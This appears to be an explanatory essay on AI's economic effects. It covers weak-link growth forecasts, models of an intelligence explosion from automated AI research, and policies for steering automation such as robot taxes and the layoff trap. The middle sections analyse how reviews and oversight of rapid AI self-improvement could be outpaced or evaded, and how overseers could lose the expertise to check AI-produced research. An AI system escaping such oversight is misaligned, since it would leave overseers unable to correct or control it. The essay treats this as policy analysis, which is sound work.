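The economists claim that output growth will probably accelerate slowly, given their measurements and the elasticity they use. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, goes further and suggests that a 75-year delay before explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with inequality, political economy and AI's existential risks. That summary used the January numbers. In the March version, the delay in the fast case is less than half as long.

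Jones drew a similar practical lesson in a February 2026 talk, urging people to "use the intervening years to prepare" and listing political economy, inequality and the race between AI companies among the things to prepare for. The advice is sensible, but the model doesn't include a government, a regulator or an election. The idea that institutions will have enough time is an inference that depends on several things the simulations don't address.

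In the historical case, an economy heading for explosive growth looks the same for 75 years as one heading for stagnation, so a finance ministry could not tell from GDP figures which future to plan for. It would have to watch something else, such as how many tasks still need people.

Institutions would also have to move faster than the weak links disappear. Conversable Economist lists organisational and political change among the things that can hold growth back. If a slow licensing board keeps AI out of hospitals, for example, growth is slower and there is more time. But the same slowness could keep the government from reforming its tax system in time, so the country could easily gain nothing from the delay.

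Finally, some occupations can change quickly even while total output grows slowly. Jones expects weak links to protect some workers and not others. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so radiologists have grown in number and earn more since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Jones thinks pay will fall for Uber drivers, because AI may take over their whole job. Pay could fall this way in a large occupation while GDP stayed close to its usual 2% growth trend, and a government would need to respond then, decades before any acceleration in growth.

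### Working around the bottleneck

Critics of the forecasts doubt that bottlenecks will last as long as they used to. Firms have good reason to get around them. An insurer might use AI to process claims in seconds but still send an adjuster to look at each damaged car. It could remove that bottleneck by changing how it handles claims, such as by asking customers for photographs or paying small claims without an inspection.

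Jones and Tonetti's model can accommodate this up to a point. They treat a new way of doing an old task as an improvement in the machines that do it. Tilling, for example, remains the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. In their forecasts, however, every new idea adds to a single stock that improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that researchers would concentrate on the bottlenecks, because clearing them pays best. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models something similar. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment flows towards those where machines have the least data, and automation keeps advancing.

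The best reply is that firms have always been able to profit from clearing bottlenecks. The historical data already include their efforts to do so, and US growth still stayed near 2%. Reorganising can also be slow. Jones (2025) pointed out in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, that electricity took decades to raise output, partly because firms had to redesign their factories.

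Coey's stronger argument is that AI might change the numbers that Jones and Tonetti took from the past. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments, so that the same research budget would produce more ideas. AI systems might also act as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that causes most of the drag. Coey admits that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model.

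The elasticity may change as well, if firms become better at replacing one task with another. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for their feedback index:

index ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1 − *σ*)) / current growth of GDP.

In the historical case, the index is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3%, or about 1. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 while holding everything else fixed increases it to 1.3, well above the threshold for explosive growth. An automation rate of 2.4% would have almost the same effect. Either number could plausibly be that high, so the historical case is a weak basis for ruling out explosive growth, even if machines never take over every task. It is a better guide to timing, because an index slightly above 1 can still take many decades to have a noticeable effect.

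The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person at physical work by about the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Energy and other physical limits would then be the bottlenecks. This fits the model, in which human labour no longer limits output once machines can do everything, so the disagreement is about how soon that happens. Bayesian Investor rightly notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But the forecast for robots by 2030 assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work, and Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that it will.

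Investment figures also suggest faster growth in the near term. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, who assume that technology companies will build data centres until another one would earn no profit. From the scale of that spending, they infer that GDP could be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher by 2030. The range is wide, and the method assumes the companies' expectations are correct. But even the low end would arrive long before the 13% gain that Jones and Tonetti's historical case projects for 2060.

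### Harm can arrive before growth

Weak links slow the gains from AI because rapid growth requires improving nearly every task. They also make damage worse, because an attacker has to disrupt only one. In the economy with two tasks, unlimited design only doubled output, but an attack that cut construction to a tenth of its normal level would reduce output from 1 to 0.18. If construction stopped altogether, output would fall to zero.

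In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that an AI better than any person at software engineering might add little to GDP, for the reasons in the table above, but warns that a bad actor could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. His May slides mention Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, alongside the warning that harms can come quickly. The blogger Future Economist, who heard Jones lecture in Berkeley, writes that harms can come sooner than most of the benefits because a limited deployment can be enough to cause harm, while most of the benefits require automating a whole chain of tasks.

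This weakens the argument that institutions have time, at least on safety. A government might reasonably spend twenty years redesigning taxes and pensions for an economy with less human work, but it could not take that long to secure banks and laboratories against dangerous software that already exists. Forecasts of slow growth don't show how soon such software will appear, because software can become dangerous without any change in the growth rate.

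Jones therefore wants spending on safety to start early. He compares AI with the Covid pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least as large. He also values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, though Jones notes that the calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be. He thinks a far smaller sum, $100 billion or a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to defend. AI companies do not bear all the risks they create, so he asks whether a tax on the chips that run AI should fund the safety spending.

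## The view that automated research could outrun institutions

Forecasts of slow growth describe the whole economy, where AI has to improve hospitals and building sites as well as software. A more worried group of researchers focuses on AI research alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose contributors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, gives several reasons why companies might automate AI research before most other work. The research happens mainly on computers, success is often easy to measure, and the companies have detailed data on their own methods and a strong commercial motive. If AI research then sped itself up, AI could change faster than governments pass laws, even while GDP grew at its usual pace.

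### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

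He had made a similar prediction in a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the situation, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. On this view, governments would have little to do once the process had started.

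But an explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better successor, yet ability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level. The argument also needs the premise that machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system can improve at general tasks without improving at the particular research activities that hold development back.

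Economists write the missing premise as an equation. Ord sets out a version, based on Jones's work on growth, for a world in which AI does research as well as people do. *A* measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, *C* is the amount of computing power, and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. *λ* measures how much extra researchers add, and is at most one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning the feedback strength is above one. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, each doubling of *A* makes growth 15% faster. If *β* is 0.8 instead, each doubling makes growth 13% slower, even though AI does all the research.

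Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of cheap digital labour, rather than intelligence. He thinks the equation may understate what could happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Research fields that speed one another up

AI progress depends on several kinds of research, including software and chip design. In Davidson and colleagues' model, research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, including the computing power it needs. Growth becomes explosive, which they define as faster than exponential, when these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

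When every field improves by 1%, new ideas become harder to find in each of them, but researchers also get better tools and more money. If the tools and money more than make up for the added difficulty, growth crosses the threshold and accelerates.

A simplified version has two fields, software and chips. Each number in the table is the fraction of a field's added difficulty that a 1% improvement offsets.

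| | Help from better software | Help from better chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Chip research | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Software research alone makes up for only 70% of its added difficulty, and chip research alone for 60%, so progress in either would slow down. Together, they make up for 110% of the added difficulty in each field, so progress in both accelerates.

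The same condition works for any number of fields. Let *e*ᵢⱼ be the elasticity that links field *j* to field *i*, meaning the percentage rise in research productivity in *i* when *j* improves by 1%. Let *β*ᵢ be the percentage fall in research productivity when *i* itself improves by 1%. Put the ratios *e*ᵢⱼ/*β*ᵢ into a matrix, as in the table. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is above one. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a set of improvements that keeps its proportions, and here it is 1.1. With two fields that each fall short alone, the test is whether the product of the two cross-links exceeds the product of the two shortfalls:

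0.4 × 0.5 > (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6), or 0.20 > 0.12.

A government could try to weaken one of the links, for instance by restricting the use of advanced AI in chip design. If this reduced the 0.5 to 0.2, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.94 and growth would slow. But if investors then put AI revenue into research in both fields, adding 0.1 to every number in the table, the eigenvalue would rise to 1.14, and a regulator who tracked only the technical links would miss the increase.

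Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other fields only 5% automated, the model reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough, which may answer the argument from weak links. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cautions that data are lacking on which research tasks will stay hard to automate and how much they would slow progress. The six-year figure also assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

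The research organisation Forethought, in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Its figures, which are judgements, are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, which gives officials time to notice and respond. Companies can use better software in further research almost immediately, so the software loop leaves governments the least time, even though Forethought gives it the lowest odds.

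### What a limit on computing power would do

Computing power is an obvious thing for regulators to limit, because chips and data centres are physical and expensive. In Ord's equation, with *λ* at 0.6, halving *C* cuts growth by about a third, so progress that would have taken three years takes about four and a half. But the limit does not change whether *λ* is larger than *β*, so growth that was accelerating continues to accelerate from a lower rate.

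Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even if computing power stays fixed.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow. A cap on computing power could then stop the acceleration, but it would only delay it if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The evidence on how large experiments must be is mixed, so a government that relied on a cap alone would be taking a considerable risk.

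### Improvements shared between organisations

Companies also speed up one another's research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small gain in AI's research ability grows or fades over successive rounds of development. A round starts with an improvement in AI and ends when that improvement has made further research more productive. The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

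*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*.

Here, *a* is the potential increase in research productivity from better AI, *χ* is the fraction of that increase that remains after testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder. Each round of gains is larger than the last if *R* is above one.

Suppose *a* is 3, *σ* is 2 and *χ* is 0.5. *R* is then 0.75, and a gain fades. If the company reorganises its work so that *χ* rises to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2, even though its AI is no more capable. Burtsev notes that *χ* can be high even with a lot of human involvement, provided the review is efficient. A regulator that tries to hold *χ* down merely by requiring people to review what AI systems produce might therefore change little.

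In Burtsev's simplest model, more money, researchers or computing power speeds up progress but leaves *R* unchanged, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI research has become self-amplifying. He allows that computing power could also raise *a* or *χ*, or shorten the rounds.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *R* rises slightly above one and drops back before AGI arrives. AGI still arrives after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. A government that waits for an obvious takeoff before acting could miss the whole episode. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and says no direct estimates exist for several of them.

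Sharing can push a group of companies over the threshold even if each is below it on its own. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.8 alone, and each gains another 0.3 by learning from the other's papers and software and hiring some of its staff. The pair's *R* is then 1.1, by the same arithmetic as for software and chips. An inspector who examined each company separately would miss this self-amplification.

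Burtsev simulates three arrangements, using made-up values for the links between organisations:

| | Research effort | Length of a round | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open, competing developers | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.8 |
| Global competition between blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.45 |

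Superintelligence here means AI well beyond AGI. The open developers get from AGI to superintelligence fastest, even though they make the least effort, because they share their improvements. The arrangements differ in several ways at once, so the table is not evidence of how real companies would behave.

If sharing matters this much, a regulator could restrict it, for example by limiting the publication of algorithms or the release of models that anyone can download and modify. This would have serious drawbacks. Outside safety researchers and critics depend on the same openness, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. Restrictions could also give companies a reason to merge so that they can keep sharing within one firm. The industry as a whole might then progress more slowly, but one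 company could be far ahead of the rest.

### The length of a round

Equations like the one for *A* treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, which must shrink towards zero for a model to reach infinity.

He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. By the end of year four, they have completed infinitely many doublings.

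If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and speed then doubles every three months. Growth becomes exponential, so speed never reaches infinity, but it increases sixteenfold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start.

Ord's theorem requires two things for reaching infinity: the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the improvements must add up to an unlimited amount. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, never take more than two years in total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total grows without limit. Huge improvements in each round can't compensate for this, but even small ones can be enough if the rounds shrink quickly.

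This is another reason not to take the six-year singularity literally, but it is much less reassuring for institutions. Ord describes a measure of intelligence that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year, but still finite. He also warns that a tenfold speed-up of today's progress would bring a decade of change each year, which could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated again.

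A regulator could act on the length of a round. In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, a gain can grow by at most a factor of *R* per round. With *R* at 1.2, that limit is 1.44 times a year for six-month rounds and nearly nine times a year for one-month rounds. Longer rounds would slow growth even if *R* stayed above one.

Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and its later training on tasks with checkable answers. A duration should be easier to audit than a claim about intelligence. But he shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens later. Near the threshold, small errors in rough data could reverse the forecast. Governments may have to decide on limits without knowing which side of the threshold they are on.

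### Why slow rules lose force

If a law takes two years to pass, more rounds of development will happen in that time as the rounds get shorter. The table assumes each round improves AI by 20%. It also shows what happens if a government has already required a one-month review in every round.

| Length of a round | Rounds during two years of lawmaking | Improvement by the time the law passes | Length with a one-month review |
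|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | about 2 times | 7 months, or 17% longer |
| 3 months | 8 | about 4 times | 4 months, or 33% longer |
| 1 month | 24 | about 80 times | 2 months, or 100% longer |

If each round of AI improvement takes six months, AI becomes twice as good in the time legislators take to pass a law. If each round takes one month, the AI they had in mind is far out of date by the time the law passes. Annual inspections and safety standards that take a year to revise fall behind in the same way.

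A compulsory review in every round, by contrast, slows development more as rounds get shorter, because no round can take less than the month the review requires. If a legislature sets up the review early, its effect therefore grows without further legislation, but a legislature that waits will act too late.

The brake works only if the review covers every round. Companies could improve a model repeatedly without training a new one, or combine many small changes into a single approved step. They would also have more to gain from evasion when the review doubled the length of a round than when it added a sixth. The reviewers would need to understand what they were looking at, too. As AI takes over more of the research, people may lose the expertise to find problems in it, one of the main worries in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

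That paper recommends preparing rules in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. A government could limit how fast capabilities may rise and arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research workloads. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, much as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Powers that can take effect this quickly are also easy to abuse, and the paper warns that a government might slow research everywhere except at a favoured company.

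Institutions could also use AI to speed up their own work. This should help most where the threat and the defence are both digital, as in computer security. It would help less against a biological virus designed using AI. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture it and vaccinate others one at a time, while the virus spreads by itself.

### Whether physical and legal delays are enough

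The main objection is that institutions do not need to create delays, because many already exist. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Ord estimates that some parts of the loop take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Others take only seconds, such as changing the software around a model, but he expects improvements to these to run out quickly unless the slower parts advance too.

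Adding more AI researchers can't always make up for delays, either. If one experiment depends on the result of another, a thousand researchers may finish no sooner than ten. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this as a reason to expect an explosion later than simple models predict. Outside the laboratory, obtaining specialised materials and regulatory approval adds further delays.

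These delays make an explosion to infinity very unlikely, and they could keep much of ordinary life changing slowly enough for governments to follow. They offer less protection against rapid change inside AI companies. A three-month minimum still allows eight rounds during two years of lawmaking. The minimum could also fall as companies find more efficient ways to train models or improve existing ones without starting again, though how far they can take this is unknown.

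Legal delays mostly apply when a product reaches the public. A clinical trial can hold back an AI-designed medicine, but it doesn't stop a company from using the same AI to build a better AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, existing reporting laws either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. If governments want a legal minimum for how long each round of AI improvement takes, they will have to create one, and that will be easier while a round still takes months.

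## The view that public policy can redirect automation

Some economists think governments can influence which tasks machines take over and who gains, by changing what firms pay for machines and labour and by choosing what research to fund. Limits on the pace of AI research would not determine either outcome. Fortune reports that Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to worsen economic and political inequality unless governments deliberately redirect it.

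Economists who hold this view give two main reasons for intervening. One is that higher wages may be a cheaper way to help workers than taxes and benefits. The other is that firms can harm one another when they automate, so even their owners would gain if firms automated less.

### Which innovations help workers

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) assesses whether an innovation is good for workers by how well it complements labour, how much of the product's value goes to labour, and how well off the affected workers are. *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek) adds the size of the market and how much more people buy when the price falls. In slides on their research, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrast Google Maps, which let millions of people earn money as drivers, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which could put millions of drivers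 out of work.

But helping workers get more done doesn't always raise their pay. If an app lets taxi drivers make twice as many trips an hour, and cheaper fares lead passengers to take only 50% more trips, the industry needs 25% fewer driving hours, whereas it needs 50% more if trips triple. In an earlier draft of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) suspect that ride-sharing apps have reduced the driving hours needed.

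The draft concludes that if capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other, which Korinek and Stiglitz consider the more realistic case, a government that wants higher wages should favour innovations that make capital more productive. This is in tension with the usual advice to build AI that augments workers. Better machines make labour scarcer relative to capital, which raises wages, while more productive workers make labour more plentiful. The conclusion applies only to machines that improve at the tasks they already do, since machines that take over new tasks can still lower wages.

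### Steering when redistribution is costly

Governments have a reason to steer technology for the sake of wages because redistribution is expensive and politically difficult. Korinek cites an estimate that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion. If governments could move money between people at no cost, they could let firms choose whatever technology produced the most and compensate the losers.

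A model in the 2021 draft shows what steering costs instead. Machines do a fraction *A* of all tasks and people do the rest, so that

output = (*K*/*A*)^*A* × (*L*/(1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*),

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Owners of capital receive the fraction *A* of output, and workers receive the rest. With 0.4 units of capital and 0.6 of labour, output is highest when machines do 40% of tasks, which is also what firms choose if left alone. Setting that output at $100 gives these results for lower levels of automation:

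| Tasks automated | Total output | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 30% | $97.90 | $68.50 | $29.40 |
| 20% | $91.30 | $73.00 | $18.30 |

Cutting automation from 40% to 30% gives workers another $8.50 and reduces output by $2.10, a loss of about 25 cents for each dollar workers gain. Steering automation is therefore better than using taxes and benefits if those waste 50 cents for each dollar they deliver, but worse if they waste only 10 cents. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient.

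Going further soon becomes expensive. The cut from 30% to 20% gives workers $4.50 more but costs $6.60 of output, or almost $1.50 for each dollar workers gain. So even a government with a poor safety net would want to limit how far it steers automation. The model also leaves out growth and assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly one, so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than estimate it for a real economy.

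### Why redistribution eventually works better

Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering it first increase. Beyond a critical threshold, those benefits decline and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

Such a threshold can arise because falling wages have two opposing effects. Each extra dollar matters more to workers as they become poorer. But steering helps them by raising their wages, and even a large percentage rise in a low wage is little money.

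To see how the two effects combine, assume that workers receive $5 in public support for every hour they work, that steering raises wages by 10%, and that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. The last two columns show the benefit to the worker, with the benefit at a wage of $20 set to 1.

| Hourly wage | Rise from steering | Benefit of that rise | Benefit of $1 more in support |
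|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| $10 | $1.00 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| $5 | $0.50 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| $2 | $0.20 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| $1 | $0.10 | 0.9 | 17.4 |

Steering helps most when the wage is $5, equal to the support. As the wage falls below that, the pay rise from steering shrinks faster than the worker's need grows, while a dollar paid directly keeps becoming more valuable. With only $2 of support, steering would help most at a wage of $2. Steering probably also sacrifices more output as machines improve, because it holds back more productive machines.

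As machines produce more, there is more output to share. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz argued that under plausible conditions, governments could compensate those who lose out through taxes that do not distort the economy, even if machines dominated human labour. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests public stakes in AI companies, or a basic income that starts small and grows with non-labour income. He sees steering as a way to gain time to build such institutions.

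Steering might still matter beyond the threshold because work gives people status, company and a sense of purpose as well as income, and firms have little reason to consider these benefits when they choose technology. According to the 2021 draft, steering should focus more on them as people receive more money regardless of work. A hospital might then choose software that gives nurses more time with patients over a cheaper system that keeps them at a screen.

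### The layoff trap

The second argument for intervention applies even if one cares only about firms' profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate so much that they lower their own profits. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays them off reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own.

In a simple example, five identical firms pay workers 1 per task. A machine does the same task for 0.3, so switching saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace only 30% of their lost pay. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the industry by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The five firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates loses only 0.07 in sales.

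Automation also becomes harder as it spreads, because firms automate the easiest tasks first. With friction of 1, the extra cost of automating one more task equals the share already automated. A firm therefore automates tasks until that share reaches 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63. If the five firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of demand and stop at 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

In general, let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost demand, *k* the friction and *N* the number of firms. Then

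- each firm automates (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks,
- the joint optimum is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, and
- a tax of *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task closes the gap.

Here the tax is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is the harm each automated task does to the other four firms. The firm's remaining gain per task is 0.7 − 0.07 − 0.28 = 0.35, so it stops automating at 35%.

| Tasks automated | Rise in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
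|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 35%, the joint optimum | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| 63%, what competing firms choose | 0.022 | 0.559 |

Competition costs the firms almost two-thirds of what they could have gained from automation. With very many firms, automation would reach 70% and the gain would vanish. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of demand. Cheaper machines raise the competitive level of automation and the level that is best for the firms jointly by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. But if a machine also produces more than a worker, the gap widens. Each firm automates to take sales from its rivals, but none gains market share because they all do it.

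Whether the tax benefits everyone, as the table suggests, depends on who gets the revenue. The tax raises 0.098 per task. If firms got none of it back, their profit would be 0.037 lower than with no automation, so they would have good reason to oppose the tax. They would need about 60% of the revenue back to be as well off as without the tax, before counting any extra spending by the workers who received the rest.

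### Why basic income, profit taxes and agreements fall short

A universal basic income raises spending by a fixed amount, no matter what any firm does. Firms' revenue rises, but one more machine still saves 0.7 and costs its owner 0.07 in lost sales, so firms keep automating 63% of tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that the higher profits could attract new firms, which would widen the gap.

A tax on profits also leaves automation unchanged. With a 20% tax, a firm keeps 80% of any profit, so the most profitable level of automation before the tax is still the most profitable after it. The revenue could still pay for benefits.

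An agreement between firms to limit automation would address the right problem, but each member would gain by breaking it. If all five firms kept automation to 35%, each would gain 0.061 per task, but a firm that secretly returned to 63% while the others stayed at 35% would gain 0.100. Rivals would struggle to notice because they cannot see how much of its work another firm has automated. If four firms kept an agreement without the fifth, they would choose 42% rather than 35% because they would ignore the harm to the fifth.

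Payments that go only to displaced workers work better than a basic income. If wage insurance and retraining replaced 60% of lost pay instead of 30%, lost demand would fall from 0.35 to 0.20 per task. Firms' automation rate would rise slightly to 66%, but the joint optimum would rise to 50%, narrowing the gap between them from 28 percentage points to 16. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be the right correction.

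### What the trap depends on

The theory holds only if lost wages become lost sales. In the basic model, the owners of firms spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent half their profits there, firms would automate 58% of tasks, down from 63% but still far above the joint optimum of 35%. Falling wages would also help only partly. At a wage of 0.8, firms would automate 44% of tasks, while the joint optimum would be 22%.

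Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that modelling a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less elsewhere. They may be right, but a single-industry model could also overstate the problem. Money that firms pay for AI becomes someone else's income, and profits that owners save can finance new factories or data centres, so total demand could hold up even as one industry's sales fell. The model leaves out these flows, so it cannot show that an economy-wide trap exists.

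A more serious problem is how the model measures losses. In the basic version, a firm produces the same amount however much it automates, and prices fall until customers buy everything, so lower demand makes goods cheaper but leaves none unsold. The model includes the firms' lost revenue but not what customers gain from the lower prices. When discussing more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure understates gains in consumption, and they say they are not claiming that better AI makes society worse off overall.

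Because of the same omission, the formula would imply a complete ban on automation in this example if a government valued a dollar of workers' income at half a dollar of profit. Few people would accept that for the economy as a whole, because workers benefit from cheaper goods. The trap is more convincing as an explanation of why competing firms might automate too much than as a guide to the right tax.

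Economists can test for a layoff trap by looking at profits. Cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits, but in a layoff trap, profits would fall as firms laid off large numbers of workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to show this, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms.

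### Other reasons to tax automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare their argument with three others, each of which would apply even if an industry had only one firm. Beraja and Zorzi (2025) focus on workers who cannot borrow enough to support themselves while changing jobs. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. Cheap loans or income support during retraining might address this problem more directly than a tax on machines.

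Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) justify a robot tax on the grounds that the transition is hard for workers who could not plan for today's robots, such as someone who became a machinist thirty years ago. Students choosing a career now can plan for them, so the best tax falls to zero as the older workers retire. If AI kept changing which occupations were safe, students could not plan either, and the case for ending the tax would be weaker.

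Costinot and Werning (2023) justify corrective taxes on distributional grounds. If automation makes poorer people worse off and other ways of helping them are imperfect, a tax can be worthwhile even though it reduces output. Korinek and Stiglitz reason similarly, and a government could accept this argument even if it rejected the layoff trap entirely. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue for a tax on different grounds, that firms respond to wages above the value of workers' time.

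These reasons support different tax rates and end dates, and a government can't simply add the rates together. A tax that slows layoffs to protect poorer workers also reduces the loss of demand, which leaves less for a second tax to correct.

### Tax reform, research funding and worker voice

Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson favour a broader programme that combines tax reform, research funding and a stronger voice for workers. Korinek's proposals cover the same areas and include cutting taxes on labour, which he describes as the most heavily taxed input in the economy. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, including $5 in payroll tax, and a machine costs $28, the firm buys the machine. Without the payroll tax, the clerk costs $25 and keeps the job. The government can make this change without deciding whether the machine is harmful, because it is only removing a cost it had added to labour.

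The effect could fade if wages rose enough to offset the cut. Workers would then take home more pay, but firms would have the same incentive to automate as before. The government would also have to replace the lost revenue, and a new tax on consumption would cancel some of the workers' gain.

Governments fund or carry out a good deal of AI research. Korinek suggests requiring grant applicants to assess how their work would affect different kinds of workers. The choice of projects can matter a lot. In a model by Korinek and Stiglitz, scientists can work on raising efficiency in general or on automating unskilled work. Automation research lowers unskilled wages if machines can replace unskilled workers easily enough, that is, if the elasticity of substitution is above 1/*α*. Here *α* is the percentage rise in output from a 1% improvement in general efficiency. With *α* at 0.5, the elasticity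 would have to be above 2.

The case for worker voice rests partly on workers' knowledge of which tools help them and partly on bargaining power. In the 2021 draft, firms give up some productivity to make jobs less specialised, because workers who are easy to replace cannot demand as much pay. Managers may also prefer machines because they are easier to supervise than workers. Unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent a company's staff) could resist both tendencies.

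Works councils would do less about the layoff trap. Staff can bargain over their own jobs, but when laid-off workers spend less, the lost sales fall mostly on other companies, which take no part in the bargaining. A works council also represents people who already have jobs, so its members might block a tool that would let less skilled applicants do the work.

### Telling replacement from assistance

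Critics doubt that officials can identify the technologies they should discourage. Hospital software that replaces one radiologist may help another work faster. Korinek admits that the effects of an invention are hard to judge before it exists, and that even an intelligent assistant can leave workers less skilled and reduce them to following instructions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats how to define AI activities and those who carry them out as a persistent question in tax design.

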